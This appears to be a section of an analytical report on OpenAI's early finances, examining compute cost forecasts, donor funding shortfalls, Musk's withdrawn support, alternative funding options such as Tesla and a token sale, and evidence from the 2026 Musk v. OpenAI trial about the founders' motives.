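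OpenAI spent about a third of Brockman's upper bound in 2018. This doesn't show that his estimate was wrong, because an upper bound is meant to be high and OpenAI might have spent more if it had had more money. By January he was planning on a much larger scale, telling Musk that within three years OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a "massive AI data center" and the best software team in the field.

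The charity had $19.2 million in cash and savings at the end of 2018, according to its tax return, enough for about four and a half months at the rate it had been spending. Altman's email that December, three months before the charity announced OpenAI LP, suggests a more comfortable position, since he expected the money to last about two years.

Altman must have been counting on money that had not yet arrived. Donors gave $33.6 million more in 2019, less than a year's spending at the 2018 rate. OpenAI LP raised more than $100 million from its first investors that year, and Altman had been planning to sell stakes since the spring of 2018. He therefore probably included investors' money in his two-year figure, so the email is weak evidence that OpenAI could have continued on donations alone.

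The estimate stayed close to $10 billion over this period. In July 2017 it was an upper limit for hardware, but according to OpenAI, the 2019 estimate also included staff.

### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI argued publicly that costs were rising in May 2018, when it published *AI and Compute* by Dario Amodei, then its research director, and Danny Hernandez. They estimated how much computing went into training the best-known AI systems since 2012. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.

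"AI and Compute", an analysis OpenAI published in 2018, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than 11-fold a year. It had grown by a factor of more than 300,000 between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. If it had doubled every two years, in line with the long-run improvement in computer chips, it would have grown only about sevenfold.

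The increase came mostly from researchers using more chips at once and spending more on them, and only partly from faster chips. Amodei and Hernandez thought that the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, and that the trend could continue for several more years. If it had continued, the hardware for a single run would soon have cost billions.

Growth in training compute slowed. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) studied 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010. At that rate, a training run becomes about 1,000 times larger in five years, compared with about 200,000 times larger under the earlier estimate of a doubling every 3.4 months.

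A weakness of the original trend was that its last data point, AlphaGo Zero, was an unusually large project for its time. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released two and a half years later, used only about twice as much computing as Amodei and Hernandez had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. Their trend would have predicted several hundred times as much.

The correction weakens the case that OpenAI needed billions right away, but not that it would need them eventually. Even at the slower rate, the compute used in training runs grows fourfold every year, and chip prices don't fall nearly fast enough to offset that growth. A charity would have had to increase its donations severalfold every few years just to keep up.

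### What the GPT models cost to train

OpenAI's main products grew out of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word. Outside estimates of what these models cost to train provide a check on the forecasts.

- GPT-2 (2019) cost about $43,000. This is Karpathy's estimate, based on 32 of Google's AI chips running for a week at $8 an hour each.
- GPT-3 (2020) cost about $4.3 million, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*.
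- GPT-4 (2023) cost about $78 million by the same report's estimate. When someone asked Altman in April 2023 whether it had cost $100 million, he answered that it was more than that.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower estimate for training GPT-4, $40 million. It counts only the electricity and the share of the chips' working life used in training, while Stanford's estimate was based on the price of renting the chips. The paper puts the cost of buying them at about $800 million. Even if a lab can afford to rent a cluster for a few months, somebody has to be willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to build it.

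OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced OpenAI LP. GPT-2's final training run, at $43,000, took a tiny part of the charity's budget, and even GPT-3's would have taken only about a seventh of the charity's cloud bill for 2018. But a lab also pays for failed attempts, smaller test models and salaries, so these figures don't establish that donors could easily have paid for both models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of it did not go into the final training of models it released.

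Total spending is therefore a better test of the $10 billion forecast, which turned out to be much too low. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*. That is five times the original estimate for the whole project, and about $137 million a day, slightly more than donors gave the charity in total from 2016 to 2021.

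The comparison slightly exaggerates how far off the forecast was. Sutskever was estimating only the cost of inventing AGI, while the $50 billion covers all of OpenAI's computing, including what it needs to serve paying customers in a business with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI's board had already conceded in December 2024, when the company was much smaller, that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined".

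OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 2.5-fold a year on average from the 2018 cloud bill to the 2026 plan. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models has grown at almost the same rate since 2016, 2.4-fold a year. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders correctly expected costs to grow exponentially and soon far exceed what the charity was raising, but they misjudged where the growth would stop.

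### Keeping up with Google

All of these forecasts assumed that OpenAI would compete with the richest companies in the world. Sutskever wanted it to have the best results in AI every year and hoped to put it on "an almost equal footing with Google on compute". OpenAI arguably needed billions only because it had chosen to match Google.

Business Insider reported that DeepMind lost $366 million before tax in 2017 on revenue of $71 million, which implies costs of about $437 million. OpenAI spent $28.7 million that year, about a fifteenth as much, and DeepMind was only one part of Google's work on AI.

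Karpathy thought there was little point in carrying on at a smaller scale. In the email Musk forwarded in early 2018, excerpted on AI Singapore's website, Karpathy warned that a lab that couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy its advances and use them at a much larger scale. This is a good argument against a small, open lab that tries to advance AI in general, but a weaker one against a small lab that works on safety, since it would presumably be good if Google copied its work.

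OpenAI's defenders can reply that the technology is expensive to build, with or without competitors. Altman testified about the money needed to develop what Axios called "safe and powerful" AI, not to beat a rival. Sutskever's comparison with particle physics supports this reply, since a lack of competitors doesn't make a small accelerator any more useful to a physicist.

The reply explains why AGI might cost billions, but not why OpenAI had to spend the money so soon. Sutskever expected hardware to become ten times faster every year. If he was right, a lab that waited a year could have run the same experiment for perhaps a tenth of the price, and a charity with no competitors would have had good reason to wait. Progress turned out to be slower, but waiting still saved a great deal. In early 2026, Karpathy reported that he could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73.

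However, a lab that waited for others to go first would have given up its influence over how the first AGI was built, and the founders had started OpenAI to have that influence. It would also have relied on others paying to find out which experiments were worth repeating. OpenAI needed billions because it wanted to be among the first, which Altman had wanted since his first email to Musk in May 2015, two years before Sutskever estimated the cost.

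## Whether donors could have paid

OpenAI needed billions of dollars to be among the first to build AGI, and its leaders came to believe that donors would never give that much. They may have been right, either because donors didn't have the money or because they preferred to spend it on something else. But OpenAI may also have raised too little because it didn't ask enough people for enough money, in which case its experience would be poor evidence of what donors would do for another lab. Each of these explanations therefore needs its own evidence.

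### The plan for $35 million a year

OpenAI's working budget was always far smaller than the $1 billion pledge. In February 2016, two months after the announcement, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more than he had first budgeted because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted it to grow. According to The Verge, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman was to give $10 million a year, and they expected $5 million a year from everyone else. That makes $105 million over three years, close to the $100 million that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise before Musk suggested a bigger number.

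Donors gave OpenAI $96.9 million from 2016 to 2018, or 92% of what this plan called for, but Altman and Musk had expected a different split. By the end of 2018 Musk had given roughly $32 million of his $60 million share. Public evidence ties only $3.8 million to Altman, whose share was $30 million. Unless he gave more than that, the other donors gave about $60 million, though their share was only $15 million.

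It is hard to argue that donors failed OpenAI in its first three years. They paid for the lab its founders had in mind in early 2016, when Sutskever still thought large clusters of machines played a minor role. The founders then decided they needed a much more expensive lab.

### Musk stops his quarterly gifts

Musk made his last $5 million quarterly payment in May 2017, according to a deposition that Techyes describes. In August his money manager, Jared Birchall, held back the next one, and Musk told him to keep holding it back. Lawler (2026), in *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*, part of The Verge's live coverage of the trial, reproduces an email that lawyers presented there. In it, Birchall explained that the payment had been ready to go when he learned that Musk had paused the funding "until they came to terms on the right path moving forward". Musk and the other founders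 were then negotiating over a for-profit company that he wanted to control.

On 20 September, after Brockman and Sutskever objected to his terms, Musk wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Without one, he felt he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He had already withheld at least one payment by then, so he probably had other reasons besides the fear that they would leave.

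Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, their go-between with Musk, that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit and knew they would have to promise to stay. But according to OpenAI, Zilis told them in October that Musk wanted two more board seats and agreements not to quit for a certain time and not to poach staff. They never accepted these terms, and Musk did not resume his quarterly gifts.

He did keep paying the rent. *After I received these reassurances* reports his trial testimony that after the others assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, "I continued to donate over $10 million". Nearly all of this must have been rent, which would have come to about $9 million by September 2020 at the $3 million a year he described.

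The loss of the quarterly gifts left OpenAI short of cash. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, another report from the trial, quotes Altman as saying that "we were kind of running the org on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash". The tax return supports his account, showing that OpenAI had $6.8 million in cash and savings at the end of 2017, enough for less than three months at that year's average rate of spending.

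OpenAI says Reid Hoffman then "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". It hasn't published the amount, but he gave about $10 million if he replaced the two payments Musk would normally have made in the second half of 2017. Five years later, when Hoffman started a competing lab, Altman wrote in his favour that "he supported us in a moment where no one else would", according to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026).

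Altman was exaggerating a little, because somebody had promised OpenAI $20 million before the end of 2017. OpenAI also seems to have borrowed from someone close to it. The 2018 return that Siviq reproduces shows $3.0 million in loans from officers and directors at the start of the year and none at the end. Siviq lists the loans among OpenAI's assets, but the balance sheet only adds up if OpenAI was the borrower. The lender may have been Altman, who had agreed in 2016 to lend $10 million and had apparently provided only part of it.

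Musk testified that, as far as he knew, the end of his donations never left OpenAI unable to cover a critical expense. That may well be true, but only because other people provided money.

### The 2018 fundraising drive

Musk had done some of OpenAI's fundraising. In July 2017 he told Brockman that he was going to Sun Valley, the annual gathering of technology and media executives in Idaho, and would ask somebody there to donate. By November he had lost hope. Brockman's notes of their meeting that month, which OpenAI published, record him saying that fundraising was "super hard". He said he had tried to persuade Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office", and that Dustin Moskovitz had donated but never visited in person. He also said that many of the backers named on OpenAI's website had paid nothing, and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion estimate.

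He still encouraged Brockman and Sutskever to try. He offered to give donors any fancy title they liked and to take a lesser one himself, and he didn't mind if they recruited people who only wanted access to him. Brockman came away excited. He wrote that if they succeeded, they would show Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Because Brockman wrote this privately, it is good evidence that he meant to make a real effort.

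According to OpenAI's account, which gives no figure, Musk congratulated the team in mid-January 2018 on a successful fundraise. On 31 January Brockman sent Musk a short report, which OpenAI published in 2024, on his conversations with potential backers. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments".

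PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'* gives some of the names OpenAI had redacted. Brockman suggested six board members from among the people he had been talking to: Hoffman; Gabe Newell, who co-founded the video game company Valve; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur; Herb Allen, whose investment bank hosts the Sun Valley conference; and Terah Lyons, who ran a nonprofit on AI policy. He was proposing them as directors, so he may not have asked all of them for money.

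OpenAI's target for 2018 was $100 million. Altman testified that it raised slightly less than $50 million, which matches the $49.9 million in the tax return. *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists the major donors that came up in his testimony:

- Hoffman, through his Aphorism Foundation.
- Newell, who gave $20 million in 2018 according to PC Gamer.
- Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.
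- Fidelity Charitable, whose gifts probably included some of Musk's rent.
- Amazon Web Services.
- Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

It is unclear how much most of these donors gave, or whether they all gave in 2018. Alameda only started trading in late 2017, so its gift may have come after 2018. Only Hoffman and Amazon were among the nine funders OpenAI named in 2015.

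Some of the $50 million would have come in without the fundraising drive. Musk paid about $3 million in rent that year. Open Philanthropy was due to pay $10 million under its 2017 grant, or $20 million if it paid the last instalment early. The drive therefore probably raised $27 million to $37 million. Newell's gift was more than half of that, and he may well have been the donor who promised $20 million in 2017.

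OpenAI also held $15.3 million at the end of 2018 that it had received but not yet counted as income. If this came from donors who had attached conditions to their gifts, the fundraising drive went better than Altman's figure suggests. It could instead have been early money from investors.

### How much money donors had

Some potential donors were certainly rich enough to pay. In June 2015, Altman first proposed a governing board of himself, Musk, Gates, Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Forbes estimated that the last four were together worth well over $100 billion in early 2018. Gates alone had about $90 billion and could have paid the whole $10 billion.

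Musk was worth about $20 billion, mostly in shares of Tesla and SpaceX, so he could not have paid $10 billion without selling or borrowing against a large part of those shares. He could probably have afforded a few hundred million dollars, but he gave $38 million.

Altman made a stronger claim in October 2019, seven months after announcing OpenAI LP. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reports that he told a technology conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian compared this with United Way, a charity that reported raising $4.6 billion a year. At that rate, United Way would raise OpenAI's $10 billion in a little over two years.

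Other institutions had raised very large sums too:

- Warren Buffett pledged stock worth about $31 billion to the Gates Foundation in 2006. By 2019 he was handing over more than $2 billion of it a year.
- Harvard University raised $9.6 billion in a campaign that ended in 2018.
- Michael Bloomberg gave $1.8 billion to Johns Hopkins University in a single gift in November 2018.

Buffett's pledge alone was about three times OpenAI's estimate of $10 billion, so Altman was wrong if he had the $10 billion in mind. He did say "probably", and he may already have suspected that the estimate was too low. His claim has held up much better as a forecast. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone, which is more than Buffett's entire pledge, before adjusting for inflation.

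These charities were all quite different from OpenAI. United Way is a network of local organisations that collects small gifts from millions of people, often through their employers. Harvard has a few hundred thousand living graduates to ask, and Buffett gave to a foundation run by close friends. OpenAI was less than four years old and had no alumni, no local branches and few results that an outsider could judge. The comparison shows that donors had billions to give, but not that a new AI lab could have persuaded them to fund it.

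Whether donors could have paid also depends on the year. They could easily have afforded the $100 million that OpenAI wanted for 2018. A few dozen very rich people could have covered $10 billion over several years. But $50 billion a year would be more than a tenth of what Americans gave to charity in 2018, and it's hard to imagine donors paying that to a single lab.

### Why the same people would rather invest

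Brockman's report of January 2018 is the best evidence about willingness to donate because he was comparing donations and investments from the same people. Their wealth and their belief in AGI were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come mainly from what they would get in return. However, he gave no figures, and he had written in his November notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. He may have heard more enthusiasm for investment because he was hoping for it.

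Investors' later actions suggest that he heard correctly. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, invested $50 million, about as much as all of OpenAI's donors gave in 2018. By his account in Fortune (2026), that was twice his largest previous initial investment in 40 years of investing. A venture capital firm mostly manages other people's money and owes them a return, so it couldn't have donated that much even if its partners had wanted to. Taking investment therefore gave OpenAI access to a much larger pool of money, as well as a better chance of raising money from people it already knew.

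Few potential donors were as rich as Musk, and hardly any worried as much about AI, yet he stopped at $20 million a year. In November 2017, Brockman asked why Musk wouldn't put his personal fortune into AGI. If Musk really thought it would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" Musk's limit also suggests that less worried people probably wouldn't have given hundreds of millions.

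But there is evidence that talk of a for-profit company discouraged donors. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, Zilis wrote to Musk on 22 September 2017 that Altman had told her Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, was "irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky had possibly offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though he had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure" for that sum, Zilis wrote.

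Musk, too, had objected to paying for what might become someone else's startup. So the two largest donors of the time became more reluctant to give while the founders were discussing a for-profit. Musk's reluctance is a little odd, since he had spent the summer trying to set one up himself. But his complaint makes sense, because few people want to donate to a charity whose leaders may soon leave or turn it into a company. On this view, OpenAI's leaders made donors unwilling by looking for something better.

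That probably explains some of the shortfall in 2018, but it can't explain a gap of billions. Even if Musk had kept giving $20 million a year and Karnofsky had found the whole $100 million, OpenAI would have had only a few per cent of the $10 billion after five years. The $100 million figure is weak evidence, because it was Altman's guess and reached Musk through Zilis.

By late 2018 Musk thought that even a very successful appeal to donors would not raise enough money. In November he told Newell, who had given $20 million that year, that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could get the resources to compete with Google. On 26 December he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough" and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. A year earlier the two had hoped to raise hundreds of millions from donors with a determined effort, but if Musk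 was right, OpenAI would have failed even with that money.

Altman replied that OpenAI had a good path to the capital it needed and that its real problem was moving too slowly. By then, OpenAI was looking to investors for that capital.

### How hard OpenAI tried

OpenAI reported no fundraising expenses for 2018, the year of its biggest appeal to donors, and stated on its tax form that it had not used a professional fundraiser. Universities that raise billions employ hundreds of fundraisers and spend years courting donors. OpenAI missed a target of $100 million after, by its own account, spending nothing to reach it, so its leaders may not have had good grounds to conclude that donors would never give billions.

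No published document shows anyone asking a donor for $1 billion or more. Musk predicted in November 2017 that donors would flee from a request for $10 billion, but he doesn't seem to have tested this. OpenAI's leaders also gave the nonprofit little time to raise money. In November they decided to see what they could raise from donors. By the end of January Altman was already working on another way to raise money, and by late March he was planning to let a handful of large companies invest. Donors who knew of those plans had good reason to wait before giving.

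Musk, the biggest donor, hadn't run out of money. Bloomberg reports that he testified he "lost confidence" in OpenAI's leadership, starting during the 2017 negotiations. OpenAI could perhaps have kept him with different terms or better relations. It raised only half of its target after falling out with him, which is evidence about Musk but not necessarily much evidence about donors in general.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly point out that the tax return's fundraising questions cover only professional fundraisers and fundraising events that involve more than $15,000. Very rich people usually give $20 million because they have talked to the people in charge, not because of a gala or a hired consultant. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all spent time on such conversations. Altman took no salary from the charity, so it had no expense to record for his time. OpenAI should probably have recorded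 part of Brockman's pay as a fundraising expense, but that is a bookkeeping error and doesn't mean he wasn't asking for donations.

The lack of a billion-dollar request is also weaker evidence against OpenAI's case than it looks. Fundraisers normally ask for an amount they think a donor might give, and OpenAI's largest known gift from anyone other than Musk was $30 million. There is little point in asking for $1 billion from a donor who has turned down $50 million. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that the roughly $50 million he and Brockman had raised was not nearly enough, because OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. He had reason to be pessimistic, since he had missed a target of $100 million, which was 1% of the $10 billion.

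A published refusal would strengthen the case that donors could not have paid, but none has appeared. The emails and exhibits from the trial include Musk's complaints about Gates, but no letter in which a donor turned OpenAI down or explained why. Such letters may not exist, since people often decline by not answering. Without them, we can't tell how many donors OpenAI asked, how much it asked for, or whether they objected to the amount, the science or the people.

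OpenAI's leaders were probably right that donors would not have given billions by the early 2020s, though they reached that view without asking them. They had less reason to give up on raising hundreds of millions from donors. If Karnofsky had come up with the $100 million that Altman mentioned, it would have brought donations for 2018 to $150 million, the most Brockman thought OpenAI needed that year. But at the rate its costs were growing, OpenAI would have had to ask the same donors for several times as much within a year or two.

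## Other ways of raising money and the founders' motives

Even if donors would never have given billions, OpenAI had options other than selling stakes in a company of its own. From July 2017 to early 2018, its leaders discussed at least six ways to pay for the work. The claim that they had no choice holds only if they had good reasons to reject the others. Their personal motives also matter, because people who hope to own part of a company may not look hard for alternatives.

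### Six options

| Option | What it might have brought in | Who would have been in control |
|---|---|---|
| A for-profit company led by Musk | $200 million to $1 billion at first | Musk, then perhaps a larger board |
| A merger with the chip designer Cerebras | Fast chips, but little or no money | Unsettled, possibly Tesla |
| Joining Tesla | A budget of about $1 billion, growing quickly | Tesla, which Musk ran |
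| A sale of digital tokens | $10 billion | Probably OpenAI's board |
| A government project | No published estimate | Probably a government |
| A nonprofit with far more donations | Tens to hundreds of millions | OpenAI's board |

The first four options would have relied on investors anyway. A for-profit company sells shares, venture capitalists funded Cerebras, and most people who buy tokens hope to sell them for more. Tesla lost about $2 billion in 2017 and relied partly on money from the stock and bond markets. In the November 2017 notes that OpenAI published, Brockman wrote that Musk boasted he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week, "and have you seen that company's financials?" Only a government or donors could have funded OpenAI without expecting a return, so the founders spent most of 2017 arguing about which investors to accept and who would be in charge.

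### The company Musk wanted to control

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure before Sutskever put the cost of AGI at $10 billion in an email on 12 July 2017. In December 2016, according to The Verge, Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people felt less urgency. The day after Sutskever's email, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons". Eight days later, Brockman proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a "government project" at an unknown date.

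For the second stage they chose a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100 million at the start because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis wrote in her notes of 28 August, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that she thought $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. That was at most a tenth of the $10 billion, but a company can raise more from investors later.

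The founders found it harder to agree on the shares. Musk wanted 50–60%, and OpenAI says he told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a split that gave Musk 51.20% and themselves and Altman 11.01% each, leaving about 16% for everyone else. Musk answered one of their proposals with "you are pushing too hard here". Brockman later testified that Musk rejected a proposed split at a tense meeting and left abruptly. According to To Vima, Brockman said Musk believed his business experience entitled him to a majority.

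The board was a separate problem. Sutskever offered Musk three seats, with one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk asked for four, and on 13 September he set out how he expected the board to grow:

| Board | Musk's seats | The other founders' seats | Other seats | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's offer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Musk's plan at the start | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| Musk's first target | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
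| Musk's likely final size | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

With three seats out of six, Musk could have blocked any decision but would have needed at least one other member's vote to pass anything. The fourth seat would have given him a majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On a board of 16, he and the other founders would have seven votes between them, and if everyone else opposed them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". He called his own share, a quarter of the votes, his "min comfort level".

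But under Musk's plan, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Two directors could therefore block a new member, and Musk would appoint four, so he could have kept the board at seven members and held his majority for as long as he liked. He may well have meant to give up control, but the others would have had to trust him to do it. Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis in August that their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" guarantee that power would be spread out after two or three years.

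On 15 September, Musk's staff registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Brockman and Sutskever were about to make their final commitment, but five days later they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They objected that the structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had argued that their ability to quit was protection enough. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so quitting would not stop him. They had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" by the head of DeepMind, and they didn't want a structure that would let Musk create one.

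This objection would apply to anyone with that much power, however good their intentions. Altman gave the jury a more personal example, recalling that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was the defendant and was recalling a conversation from years earlier, so the September 2017 email is better evidence of why the talks failed.

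Musk ended the talks within minutes and said his offer was withdrawn. The founders had turned down this version of a for-profit company because of who would control it. Nobody involved had rejected the idea of forming one, and the money was available in principle.

### Cerebras, Tesla and the token sale

Cerebras was a startup designing a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Sutskever thought exclusive access to it would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition" if the design was real. Data Center Dynamics reports that his agenda included negotiating merger terms. He expected any purchase to go through Tesla, and objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission.

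The merger might have reduced the cost of computing, but OpenAI would still have needed money to pay for it. The merger also probably depended on the for-profit company, since a charity has no shares to offer a startup's owners. The published emails don't show why the merger never happened. In March 2018 OpenAI was still waiting for a chip to test, so Brockman and Sutskever would have been risking the lab on hardware they had never used.

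Tesla could have provided much more money. According to OpenAI, Musk proposed absorbing the lab into the carmaker with an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would then increase exponentially. Karpathy thought OpenAI could help Tesla build a working self-driving system in two or three years, and that Tesla could then sell enough cars to fund AI research at Google's scale. Self-driving took much longer, but investors bought Tesla's shares before it worked. Tesla sold about $12 billion of new shares in 2020 alone, more than Sutskever's estimate for all the hardware.

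Tesla is therefore the best counterexample to the claim that OpenAI had to bring in investors of its own. OpenAI's leaders turned Tesla down because they didn't want to work there or hand over the lab. In November 2017 Sutskever said he didn't want to be "locked into" something only Tesla could use, and Brockman wrote that they preferred even the nonprofit to Tesla. OpenAI later took money from Microsoft, which owes its shareholders the same duty as Tesla does, but Tesla would have owned the lab outright and was run by Musk, whom they had just refused to put in charge of AGI.

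OpenAI's leaders then tried to raise the whole sum without giving anybody control, through an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public. The ICO would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis described the plan as a kind of "instrument to purchase compute in advance", which suggests that buyers would have paid in advance for computing. Token holders don't usually get a vote, so the board could probably have kept its authority. CoinDesk's *Elon Musk once backed a $10 billion OpenAI ICO, internal notes show* (2026) reports that Musk agreed to explore the idea in early 2018. According to OpenAI, he told the others that they had solved their long-term funding problem.

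The plan lasted about two weeks after that. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about unintended effects. On 31 January Musk withdrew his support, predicting "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved, and Brockman replied that he and the others had been coming to the same view. Fortune (2026) reports that when a lawyer asked Musk about the plan at the trial, he said that some cryptocurrencies had merit "but most of them are scams".

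OpenAI's founders were probably right to give up on a token sale. The largest of the period, by the blockchain project EOS, raised about $4 billion over a year. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion in early 2018, but US regulators later made it return most of the money. OpenAI would have had to raise more than twice as much as EOS, and a similar ruling might have forced it to repay money it had already spent on computers.

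### Governments, donors and products

The published emails contain no request to any government for billions of dollars, although governments are the obvious funders for research that costs that much and may never make a profit. Governments paid nearly $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and Sutskever himself had compared AGI research with particle physics. The government project in Brockman's email of July 2017 has no budget or date.

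According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, which draws on reporting by The New Yorker, former employees say Brockman suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would need to pay because the situation "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that people only discussed ideas at a high level.

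The founders might have had two reasons to avoid governments. A government that paid billions for AGI would presumably want to control it, and might want it for its army. Public funding is also slow, and the founders thought they were in a race. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have written them down at the time, so the evidence that OpenAI couldn't have got public money is much thinner than the evidence about donors.

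Brockman ranked three options in his notes of 6 November 2017. The first was a public benefit corporation "w/ appropriate control structure", the second was a "non-profit w/ lots of funding", and the third was quitting to start something new. Keeping the nonprofit would have avoided a fight over shares and left the existing board in charge. OpenAI tried this for a few months, but the donations fell far short of what its leaders thought they needed.

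The founders could also have raised money by selling a product. Charity law allowed it, and Musk had suggested in November 2015 that the lab should eventually bring in more than it spent. But OpenAI had no product in 2017. It released its first commercial one in 2020, after investors had paid for the research behind it.

### Brockman's journal and his $30 billion stake

Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman made the change to get rich. Their best evidence was a set of private notes in which Brockman thought through his decisions. In one entry he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" If he had kept the whole 11.01% stake he proposed for himself, it would have reached $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion.

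The date of the entry matters, and sources disagree on it. Fortune reports that the judge placed it in September 2017, while Local News Matters puts it in August. Sherwood News gives August 2018, which can't be right if Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, because Musk had left six months earlier. If Brockman wrote it during the negotiations, he was considering his share in a company that all four founders were trying to set up. But *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Brockman wrote it six days after telling Musk he wanted to keep raising money for the nonprofit, which would look much worse.

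Brockman testified that the entry was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", and described a choice between accepting Musk's terms and parting ways with him. He may have been frustrated, but the question he wrote is still about money, and he wrote it for himself.

Brockman's November notes suggest dishonesty more strongly. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also thought it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

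Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Zilis had told Musk in September that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, quotes Judge Gonzalez Rogers' ruling that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding only whether the case should go to trial. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, so it did not choose between the two readings.

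Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake was worth almost $30 billion, about 225 times what donors gave the charity from 2016 to 2020. Molo asked why he hadn't donated most of it to the nonprofit. According to TechCentral.ie, Brockman defended himself by saying that the nonprofit now had more than $150 billion in equity.

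The size of the stake made a strong impression in court, but it is weak evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017, because he couldn't have known then that OpenAI would succeed on this scale. In the terms it sent investors in August 2018, OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The $1 billion question is better evidence of his motive because he wrote it before he knew how things would turn out.

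### What the fuller notes add

In January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes and accused Musk of quoting selectively. The context does help Brockman on the "morally bankrupt" line. He and Sutskever were considering whether to remove Musk from the board, and Brockman was explaining to himself why they shouldn't convert the charity behind Musk's back. The same entry records Sutskever's feeling that they "should be trying to make the non-profit work". They didn't remove Musk, who left on his own three months later.

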